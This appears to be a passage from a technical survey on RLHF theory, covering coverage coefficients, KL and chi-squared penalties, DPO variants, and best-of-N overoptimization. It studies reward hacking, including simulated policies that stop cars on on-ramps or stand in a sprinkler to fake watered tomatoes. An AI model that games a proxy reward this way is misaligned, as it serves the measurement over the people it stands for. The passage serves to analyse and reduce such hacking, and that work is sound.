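Multiplying a prompt factor by a policy factor gives an upper limit on C, but this limit can be very loose. If a topic grows from 5% of the labeled prompts to 50% of users' prompts, the prompt factor is 2.3. The policy factor is the largest coefficient for any single prompt, so one bad prompt can determine it. Suppose there is no prompt shift and the coefficient is 2 on almost all prompts but 1,000 on one in 10,000. Then C is about 10, but the upper limit is 1,000.

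### What 27 nats does to the bound

Averaging w² over the data is the same as averaging w over the policy's responses, so C² = E_π[w]. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Writing w as exp(log w) therefore gives

C² ≥ exp(E_π[log w]) = exp(KL), and so C ≥ exp(KL / 2).

In the reward-robustness benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the PPO policy was 27.2 nats from the initial policy when its gold reward peaked. At that distance C is at least 818,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C·e drops below 1 only when e is below about 0.0000012. The bound is uninformative unless the reward model's typical error is near one in a million, and no model trained on human comparisons comes close to that. (Strictly, C depends on the distance from the reward model's training data, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.)

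The bound is therefore uninformative, but that doesn't mean the policy is bad. The policy's gold reward was 1.20 points above its starting level.

Other experiments reach similar distances. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, 2024) and Song, Swamy and colleagues (*The Importance of Online Data*, 2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The table treats the reference policy as the source of the reward model's training data.

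| Policy | KL from reference | Smallest possible C | Error needed for C·e < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-800 sampling | 5.7 | 17 | 0.06 |
| PPO, Chang and colleagues | 16.3 | 3,500 | 0.0003 |
| PPO, Wang and colleagues | 27.2 | 818,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO, Chang and colleagues | 37.3 | 130 million | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| DPO, Song and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 | 5.6 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| DPO, Song and colleagues, 2.8 billion parameters | 69.0 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

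Longer responses make this worse, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. The PPO policy of Chang and colleagues diverged by at least 0.3 nats per token. At 0.3 nats per token, the divergence over a 500-token answer would be 150 nats, and C would be above 10³².

No proof that uses only C and e can give a better bound. For example, a policy that always gives one response, which the reference policy gives once in 670 billion samples, is 27.2 nats from the reference policy. If the reward model scores this response 1 and its true reward is 0, the gap is 1, but the error adds only about 0.0000012 to e. Testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses would almost certainly miss this error.

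The inequality doesn't account for the fact that a reward model gives similar scores to similar responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a second coefficient. For any two candidate reward functions, this coefficient is the largest possible ratio of their squared difference on one response to their average squared difference on the data. Suppose every candidate is a multiple of a single feature, which equals 1 for nearly all the training data and 3 for a response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹². The largest ratio is 9, so the error on the rare response is at most three times e, even though its density ratio could be enormous.

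This depends on the true reward having the assumed form. Song and colleagues use an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data compare only the first two, and people choose the second 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If the reward is linear in the features, the third response's reward must be 2 higher than the first's. Starting from equal probabilities, DPO with β = 1 then gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data lose probability, including the one people preferred. Developers have seen this happen in real DPO runs. In this example, the shift is correct if the third response is in fact the best. If the third response is bad despite its features, DPO promotes it just as strongly.

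### A small KL divergence can hide a huge density ratio

A large KL divergence guarantees poor coverage, but a small one doesn't guarantee good coverage. Take a response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹², raise it to 1%, and scale the other responses down slightly. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(10¹⁰) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.22 nats.

The density ratio of that one response is 10¹⁰ and C is 10,000, even though most developers would regard such a policy as nearly unchanged. The lower bound on C, exp(KL/2), is only 1.12.

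This example calls into question a coefficient that Chang and colleagues rely on. They define it as the largest density ratio of any response under any policy that stays within a KL budget at every token, and they say it is finite whenever the budget is. That is true for a model with a finite vocabulary, a length limit and no zero probabilities, but the coefficient can still be far too large to use. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the rarest one has a probability of at most 1 in 50,000. A budget of 0.22 nats allows a policy to raise that probability to 3.4%, a ratio of 1,700. Doing so at each of 53 tokens gives the whole response a ratio of about 10¹⁷¹. If responses could be arbitrarily long or rare, the coefficient would be infinite.

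The budget in their theorem is also much larger than 0.22. To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε against a comparison policy, they set it to 108 H⁴ R³ L³ / ε³, where H is the number of tokens, R is the largest total reward, and L is the log of another coverage coefficient. With H = 53, R = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the budget is about 850 billion nats per token. Making a token certain uses only −log of its original probability, so this budget excludes practically no policy. Chang and colleagues say the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε², but the coefficient inside the formula also grows as ε shrinks.

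Song and colleagues warn that the coefficient can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded. They later remark that their bound is never vacuous because the coefficient is finite, but the warning is more useful than this remark.

The rare response does much less damage than a C of 10,000 suggests, since only 1% of the policy's output has changed. A different change-of-measure formula, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, takes this into account. Wang and colleagues use it to justify a larger ambiguity set as the policy moves away from the reference. For any λ > 0,

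E_π[|u|] ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL + log E₀[exp(λ|u|)] ).

Suppose the reward model is wrong by 0.05 on every response except the rare one, where it is wrong by 1. With λ = 25, this formula gives an upper bound of 0.06 on the average error, which is almost equal to the actual average, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 500.

The formula can be informative even at 27 nats. If the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05 · √(2 KL), or 0.37. But the errors have to follow that curve out to about seven standard deviations, where they occur once in ten trillion responses, and no developer can sample enough responses to check that.

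The KL penalty offers some protection if training finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective. When proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, so the optimal policy could not have produced the ratio of 10¹⁰. C is then at most about 74, and C·e is below 1 if e is below 0.013. The limit does not apply if training ends at a different policy in the same KL ball.

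### Which policies the data must cover

Theorems differ in how many policies they require the data to cover. All-policy coverage limits the density ratio of every policy the method could consider, so no possible response can be too rare in the data. Single-policy coverage limits the ratio only for the best policy or another comparison policy. KL-ball coverage limits the ratio for every policy within some KL divergence of the reference.

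For example, a reference policy might give three responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. If the best policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.51 nats.

| Kind of coverage | Policies the data must cover | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy | every policy | 10,000 |
| KL-ball | every policy within 0.51 nats | 880 |
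| Single-policy | the best policy | 5 |

Song and colleagues prove that all-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for DPO to have a guarantee. It is also necessary for IPO, a related method that trains directly on comparisons. Online RLHF, which samples from the current policy during training, needs only KL-ball coverage. Under these conditions, DPO and online RLHF each fall short of the best policy by at most a constant times the coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square error of the reward model, or of the implicit reward in DPO's case.

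Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. DPO's implicit reward can be almost right on the other two and still leave some probability for the third. With β = 0.1, if the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both covered responses, those responses lose about 9.5% of their probability, all of which can go to the third. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the penalized objective is minus infinity. Online RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which would include the third one.

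The infinite loss in this result comes from the penalty, while the true reward falls by at most 9.5% of its range. Language models also give every response some probability, so all-policy coverage never strictly fails, but its coefficient is at least 10²⁴⁹ for 53 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The KL-ball coefficient is still above 10²⁴⁵ for a ball of 0.22 nats over the whole response, and the theorem for online RLHF needs a ball of 20 nats if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1. A developer can't get a usable number from either guarantee, though the proof does show a real weakness in how DPO applies its penalty.

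The separation between the methods also depends on the assumption that the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that online RLHF also fails on their counterexample if the reward model can give the unseen response an unlimited score. They consider bounded scores realistic because developers usually clip or normalize rewards, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

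They tested the diagnosis with HyPO, which is DPO plus a KL penalty computed on new, unlabeled responses from the current policy. On the 1.4-billion-parameter summarizer, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. On the larger model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. At 27.1 nats, C is still at least 750,000, so the bound remains uninformative even though the policy improved.

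*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also considers balls based on the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), with their own coverage condition. The forward version mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives, so it does even less to limit rare responses. Raising a response's probability from 10⁻¹² to 1% increases the forward KL by only 0.01 nats.

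### Faster rates under a KL penalty

Single-policy coverage is the weakest of these requirements, but several papers from 2026 show that it can be enough for unusually fast learning. Getting within ε of the best policy usually takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the gap takes four times as much data. With a KL penalty, the number can be proportional to 1/ε, so halving the gap takes only twice as much.

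This happens because the penalty makes the objective curve around its optimum. When the reward errors are small, a policy trained on the wrong reward falls short of the best penalized objective by about η/2 times the variance of those errors, where η = 1/β. The shortfall therefore depends on the squared error, which shrinks like 1/n, rather than the error itself, which shrinks like 1/√n. The variance is over the policy's responses, so relating it to the data still requires coverage.

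Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out when each rate applies. They study a bandit, a one-step decision problem, with S prompts, A possible responses and a single-policy coefficient C*. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the shortfall with n samples is ηSAC*/n when the penalty is strong and √(SAC*/n) when it is weak, where η = 1/β. With SAC* = 1,000, ten million samples and β = 0.1, the formulas give 0.001 and 0.01, and the penalty is strong enough that the smaller figure applies. Lower bounds match both rates, so no method could do substantially better across all such problems.

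Zhao and colleagues obtain the 1/ε rate for the forward KL penalty, again with single-policy coverage. Their algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it lowers the estimated reward of any response with little data. For a response that appears N times, it subtracts √(4 log(2SA/δ) / N) from the average observed reward and replaces any negative result with zero.

With one prompt, 1,000 possible responses and δ = 0.05, a response has to appear at least 43 times before the deduction falls below 1, the largest possible reward. Language models almost never write the same long response 43 times. If every response appears once, the algorithm estimates all rewards as zero and returns the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version for reward functions that generalize between responses, but that version requires both kinds of coverage coefficient to be small.

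*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves a 1/ε rate without pessimism for Q-learning, a classic algorithm that estimates the value of each action, relying only on the KL penalty. However, the sample count contains the factor exp(ηH(H + 1)), where H is the number of steps. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 500 million if a whole response counts as one step, and about 10¹²⁴³⁰ if each of 53 tokens does. Adding pessimism removes it. Song and colleagues had conjectured that online RLHF can't achieve a meaningful guarantee with single-policy coverage, because a KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. The exponential factor lends some support to their conjecture but doesn't prove it.

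All of these results measure the shortfall in the penalized objective. A policy could match the best penalized policy and still earn much less true reward than one trained with a weaker penalty. The analyses also start from numerical rewards, which human comparisons don't provide directly.

### Whether new responses help

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is to collect labels on the policy's current responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze a version of DPO that does this in rounds. The first batch of comparisons gives a rough estimate of the target policy. Updating on it moves the policy closer to the target, so the new responses cover the target better and the next batch of the same size is more informative.

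If C is the worst coverage coefficient in the region where the target might lie, getting within ε of the target takes about C · ln(1/ε) comparisons in total. Kim and colleagues prove that any method limited to the reference policy's responses needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, the two counts are about 4.6 C and 10,000 C.

Both figures contain the coefficient C, so the first batch still has to make up for the reference policy's poor coverage. C compares the spread of features instead of individual responses. It can be much smaller than the largest density ratio, but in the paper's worst-case examples it grows exponentially with the distance to the target. Using an experimental design computed before training to choose which responses to compare can remove C, and two rounds are then enough. The theory assumes log-linear policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry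 model exactly. If an AI judge with its own biases supplies the labels, the rounds converge on the judge's preferences.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) found in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that efficient online exploration is possible if some data distribution would cover every policy well, even if the learner never sees data from that distribution. The existence of a distribution that covers only the best policy isn't enough.

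*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues the opposite, that online training shouldn't help when it brings no new labels. Sampling from the policy can't create information about human preferences, and compressing the comparisons into a reward model can only lose some. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO return the same policies, whatever the coverage of the data, under three idealized conditions: optimization is exact, the set of policies includes the best solutions, and the set of reward models matches the set of rewards implicit in the policies.

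The equivalence theorem doesn't contradict the other theorems, because their assumptions differ. Song and colleagues require bounded scores from the reward model but let DPO's implicit rewards be unbounded, so the two methods can represent different sets of rewards. Kim and colleagues give the online method fresh labels, which are new information. The equivalence theorem shows that the advantage in Song and colleagues' analysis comes from restricting the reward, and that sampling alone would not produce it.

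Real training doesn't behave as the equivalence theorem predicts. The same paper compared ordinary DPO with an online version on the summarization task, using the same comparisons, starting model and loss for both. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on those comparisons picked the best and worst as a new training pair. GPT-4o judged both versions' summaries against human-written ones.

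| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not tested |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about 6 points on both models with the same number of gradient steps. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, PPO won 62.3% of comparisons and DPO won 52.6%, and PPO stayed much closer to the reference policy. PPO's advantage is harder to interpret because the two methods also use different losses and training prompts.

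*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favors the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. On this account, online training works because it favors rewards that generalize well to new responses. The coefficient C doesn't reflect that advantage because it depends only on how often each response appears in the policy's output and in the data.

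## Penalizing the policy with chi-squared instead of KL divergence

A policy's proxy reward can exceed its true reward by up to C·e, where C² is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. A developer can keep this limit small by penalizing chi-squared during training. The usual KL penalty doesn't do this, since a small KL divergence can hide a huge C. (The reward model's training responses are assumed here to come from the reference policy.)

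### How the penalty cancels the error

Suppose training maximizes the average proxy reward minus half of β times chi-squared. This penalty is (β/2)·C², apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. It grows with the square of C, so it eventually overtakes the error C·e, and for every C

C·e − (β/2)·C² ≤ e² / 2β.

However far the policy moves, it can't gain more than e²/2β from the reward model's mistakes. The penalty also discourages good policies that differ from the reference. If a comparison policy has coverage constant C*, the trained policy falls short of it by at most

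C*·e + (β/2)·C*² + e² / 2β.

At β = e/C*, this sum is 2C*·e. It depends on the comparison policy's coverage but not the trained policy's, so single-policy coverage is enough. The argument fails for a KL penalty because no fixed multiple of KL always exceeds C·e.

The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a response's density ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under KL. Under chi-squared, the ratio grows only linearly with the proxy reward and can't exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11.

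As an example, suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 98.99% of the time, a good one 1% of the time and a flawed one 0.01% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.9 and 0. The proxy is right about the first two but gives the flawed response 1, so e is 0.01. The table shows the exact optimal policies. (The values of β for the two penalties are on different scales.)

| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average true reward |
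|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 64% | 35% | 1% | 0.64 |
| KL, β = 0.05 | 3% | 90% | 7% | 0.83 |
| KL, β = 0.02 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 59% | 41% | 0.5% | 0.66 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.001 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.0002 | 0% | 94% | 6% | 0.85 |

No value of β brings the KL-penalized policy above 0.83. The policy that always gives the good response has a C* of 10, so the recommended β for chi-squared is 0.001 and the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 0.2. The chi-squared-penalized policy's true reward must therefore be at least 0.70, which is informative because the reference policy averages 0.50.

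The chi-squared penalty works here because the flawed response is rare. If it were as common as the good one, the same β of 0.001 would lead to a policy that always gives the flawed response.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues added this penalty to DPO and called the result χPO. It replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log z, with β(z + log z), where z is a response's density ratio. It also clips the difference between the two responses' rewards. The rest of the training code stays the same.

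The expression z + log z comes from a penalty equal to half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. A pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, as it did to the ordinary response in the example, and the response's reward can't be recovered from a ratio of zero. The KL term keeps every probability positive, and its weight can be very small without changing the guarantee.

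When β = 0.1 and the worse response has a ratio of 1, χPO has to raise the better response's ratio to 8.8 to represent a one-point lead. DPO has to raise it much further.

The main theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R, and that the reference policy wrote both responses in each comparison. The set Π of policies that the network can represent must include the best policy under the combined penalty. For every policy in Π, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt must differ by at most V. With n comparisons, β tuned to the comparison policy π*, and probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π̂ satisfies

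> J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · V · e^(2R) · C* · √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

The limit V caps every density ratio in Π at roughly V/β. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't amount to assuming good coverage, because the best policy under their penalty obeys the same cap and so remains in the set when policies that violate it are removed. For DPO, the set would need to contain policies with ratios as large as exp(R/β).

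Suppose the model has a billion parameters of 16 bits each. It can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 billion policies, a number whose logarithm is about 11 billion. Take R = 1, V = 2 and a constant of 1, and let the comparison policy be the reference policy itself, so that C* = 1. With 100,000 comparisons, the theorem guarantees only that χPO falls short of the reference policy by at most 4,900, although the largest possible shortfall is 1. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take about 2.4 trillion comparisons, or 27,000 times as many with R = 3 and V = 6.

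The theorem still gives a useful rate. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and the coverage of policies other than π* doesn't matter. A developer could shrink log|Π| by restricting fine-tuning to a small set of policies chosen in advance. If 10,000 bits were enough to specify any policy in the set, 1.5 million comparisons would bring the bound down to 1. But the theorem requires the set to contain the best policy, and a smaller set is less likely to.

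β is also hard to tune because the right value depends on C*, which the developer doesn't know. A default value works for every comparison policy at once, but it replaces C* in the bound with C*².

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table gives win rates averaged over three training runs.

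| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1 to 2 points. χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty, both of which severely degrade DPO's performance. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the two at the same β, where χPO has the stronger penalty and stays closer to the reference policy. Running DPO with values of β above 0.05 for two and four passes would show how much of the advantage remains.

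The guarantee also requires a single true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclic, as a group's can be, covering the best policy is no longer enough for any method. In their example, the error stays at 1/8 or more however many comparisons the developer collects.

### DPO with an added supervised loss

A simpler remedy is to combine DPO with an ordinary supervised loss, which raises the probability of the preferred responses in the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the benefit with a single comparison in which people preferred response a to response b. DPO alone can move probability to a bad response c that nobody compared, but the policy that minimizes the combined loss gives all its probability to a.

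Liu and colleagues begin their proof with a different, pessimistic algorithm. It scores each policy using the reward function that makes that policy look worst while still fitting the comparisons reasonably well, then picks the policy with the highest score. They prove that the algorithm's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n under single-policy coverage. The algorithm is impractical for language models because it must search for a new worst-case reward for every policy. Choosing the reward first and the policy second reduces the problem to DPO plus a supervised loss.

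Reversing the order is safe if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. Liu and colleagues state a slightly weaker version of this condition and note that linear reward models satisfy it. Neural networks generally don't, because the average of two networks' outputs may not match the output of any network of the same size.

Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the guarantee fails without convexity. Suppose the developer has n comparisons, and half the time the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1/(2n). The rest of the time it gives a worthless filler response. The set contains only two reward functions, which disagree about which rare response is worth 1.

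In about 14% of datasets neither rare response appears, so the comparisons fit both reward functions equally well. The supervised loss doesn't distinguish them either, because the two resulting policies give the safe and filler responses the same probabilities. If training selects the wrong function with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.5 for always giving the safe response. With the same wrong reward function and a β of about 0.03, χPO gives the worthless response less than 1% of the time.

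A convex set would let the method hedge between the two functions, because it would also contain their average, which assigns both rare responses a value of 0.5. The supervised loss would favor that average, and the resulting policy would almost always give the safe response.

The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how much real models lose. A set of two reward functions is about as far from convex as possible, and a large network can come much closer to representing the averages that convexity requires. A larger β also avoids most of the damage. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to show that a larger β also causes a shortfall, but the one they prove is only log 2 / (16 log n), or 0.006 at n = 1,000. They object that it shrinks far more slowly than 1/√n as data accumulates.

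In practice the supervised loss seems to help a little. Liu and colleagues added it to the published DPO training recipes for two 7-billion-parameter chat models. GPT-4 preferred the new versions to ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with only 150 comparisons per model, neither result is clearly different from 50%. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92.

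### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

Chi-squared also appears in a guarantee that makes no assumption about how the proxy was built. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 on the behavior of a base policy, such as the reference policy in RLHF. They say that reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's.

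Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which is the proxy minus r times the true reward, has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Therefore g − rG is at most this amount, and

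G ≥ ( g − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r.

The bound certifies an improvement only if chi-squared is below g²/(1 − r²). Applying the same inequality to the proxy alone gives g ≤ √χ², so chi-squared can't be below g². A gain of g in the proxy is therefore informative only when

g² ≤ χ² < g² / (1 − r²).

For g = 2 and r = 0.7, chi-squared has to lie between 4 and 7.8. The true gain guaranteed by the bound falls from 0.82 standard deviations at 4 to zero at 7.8. A policy in this range has a KL divergence of at most 2.2 nats from the base policy, while the fully trained summarizers discussed earlier were between 16 and 69 nats away.

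Even this narrow range may be impossible to reach. Suppose the proxy scores of the base policy's responses are normally distributed. Because probabilities can't be negative, a policy that raises the average proxy score by 2 standard deviations has a chi-squared of at least 12.4, and the policy that does so with the least KL has a chi-squared of 53.6. Certifying these policies would require correlations above 0.82 and 0.96, respectively. With r = 0.7, the bound can certify gains of at most about 1.6 standard deviations under a chi-squared penalty and 1.1 under a KL penalty.

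Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r, there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. A developer also has to estimate r from trustworthy scores of the base policy's responses. For a reward model trained on comparisons, it makes sense to subtract each prompt's average score first, because the comparisons don't determine that average.

They tested the penalty in five environments where optimizing the proxy causes reward hacking:

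- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute times. The hacking policy stops cars on the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a diabetes simulator, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
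- In a chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

In tasks with many steps, an action penalty and a visit penalty can differ. An action penalty, which RLHF uses, compares the policies' choices in each situation. A visit penalty compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart. For example, giving a patient slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the choices that an action penalty compares, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no action penalty built from an f-divergence can guarantee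 an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are the same.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
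| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid world. In the diabetes simulator, switching from actions to visits raised the KL result by 24.5, and then switching from KL to chi-squared added only 1.3. In the chatbot task, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried counting only the situations visited, and in the pandemic simulator KL then gave the best result of any penalty, −10.24.

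These results support penalties on visits more strongly than chi-squared. They also don't test the certificate, because the table lists true rewards, not the value of the lower bound. Choosing the best penalty strength for each method also required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

### Choosing among N samples

Best-of-N sampling can overoptimize a proxy without any training. In the example with three responses, it gives these results:

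| N | Good response chosen | Flawed response chosen | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.75 |
| 400 | 94% | 4% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

A few hundred samples nearly always include the good response and seldom include the flawed one. As N grows further, the flawed response becomes more likely to appear, and whenever it appears, it is selected because of its high proxy reward.

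The correlated-proxy bound supports stopping much earlier. With no ties, best-of-N has a chi-squared divergence of N²/(2N − 1) − 1. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and r = 0.7, the certified true gain peaks at 0.31 standard deviations when N = 4. Beyond N = 11, the bound no longer certifies any gain.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on methods that can only sample from the reference policy and look up probabilities and proxy rewards. When C* is at least 4, every such method has a worst case in which it falls short of some comparison policy by at least C*·e/4. The exact chi-squared policy falls short by at most 2C*·e, so no such method could improve on its guarantee by more than a factor of eight.

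Best-of-N can match this limit, up to constants, if the developer tunes N and the comparison policy has no very large density ratios. If only the average ratio is small, best-of-N may not match the limit, and it provably gets worse once N passes a threshold.

Huang, Block and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative that applies the chi-squared penalty by rejection sampling. It draws candidates from the reference policy and accepts each with probability proportional to the density ratio between the penalized policy and the reference policy. In the three-response example with β = 0.001, the largest ratio is 198, so one acceptance takes about 200 draws on average. Increasing N to 100,000 leaves the average true reward at 0.88, while the reward of best-of-N falls to zero.

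They prove that this pessimistic method's shortfall is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that the method doesn't overoptimize as N grows. They also compared it with best-of-N on GSM8K, using an open-source reward model and several language models. Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, but the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't decline.

But fixed pessimism can be too cautious. If the rare response in the example is worth 1, the proxy is correct and best-of-100,000 earns 1.00. The pessimistic policy still gives that response only 2% of the time and earns 0.90. In 2026, Wang and colleagues raised the same objection to maximizing worst-case value.

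The best β is e/C*, which differs between prompts, so a single value will penalize the policy too heavily on some prompts and too lightly on others. The developer also can't tell from the average error e whether the responses the proxy scores highest are excellent or flawed. They could find out by drawing many more samples than usual for a few prompts and asking people to judge the top-scoring responses.

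## What the guarantees require of the reward model

The theorems rely on at least seven different senses of a "correct" reward model, and a model can satisfy some without satisfying others. Knowing that a reward model is "accurate" therefore doesn't tell a developer which guarantees apply.

| What must be true | Guarantees that need it |
|---|---|
| The network can represent the true reward or the best policy | χPO, DPO with a supervised loss, DPO in rounds |
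| People choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with one shared reward | the same three |
| The average error on the training data is small | the coverage bounds of Tang and colleagues and of Song and colleagues, the limits for best-of-N |
| The errors on all possible responses add up to less than the radius | the reward balls of Wang and colleagues |
| The proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's responses | the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues |
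| Very large errors are extremely rare | the Donsker–Varadhan bound, the square-root-of-KL law |
| Annotators flip labels at a known rate | corrected versions of DPO |

The first condition, realizability, is that the reward model can represent the true reward. Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. If every training answer has 50 to 150 words, the line fits the comparisons perfectly. But it scores a 400-word answer far above a 200-word one, and this mistake would never show up in more data of the same kind. A larger network could represent the true curve, but the χPO bound would be looser.

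The WDPO and KLDPO bounds are missing from the table because they concern distances between parameters and don't refer to a true reward.

### Scores without a zero

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the absolute level of the reward for that prompt. A developer could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing any predicted choice or the best policy.

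A medical answer that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1. It may not even be acceptable, since the less dangerous of two dangerous answers can get a high score, so a safety threshold on a preference score has no fixed meaning.

The lack of a fixed zero point doesn't affect theorems about the shortfall between two policies, because both policies answer the same prompts and the constants cancel, but it does affect a floor on the average true reward. Suppose a reward model gets every difference between responses to the same prompt right, but scores half the prompts 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low. No policy can exploit this error, yet the root-mean-square error e is 0.3, so the term C·e lowers the floor by at least 0.3. To certify a floor, a developer also needs some absolute ratings, such as grades from 0 to 1.

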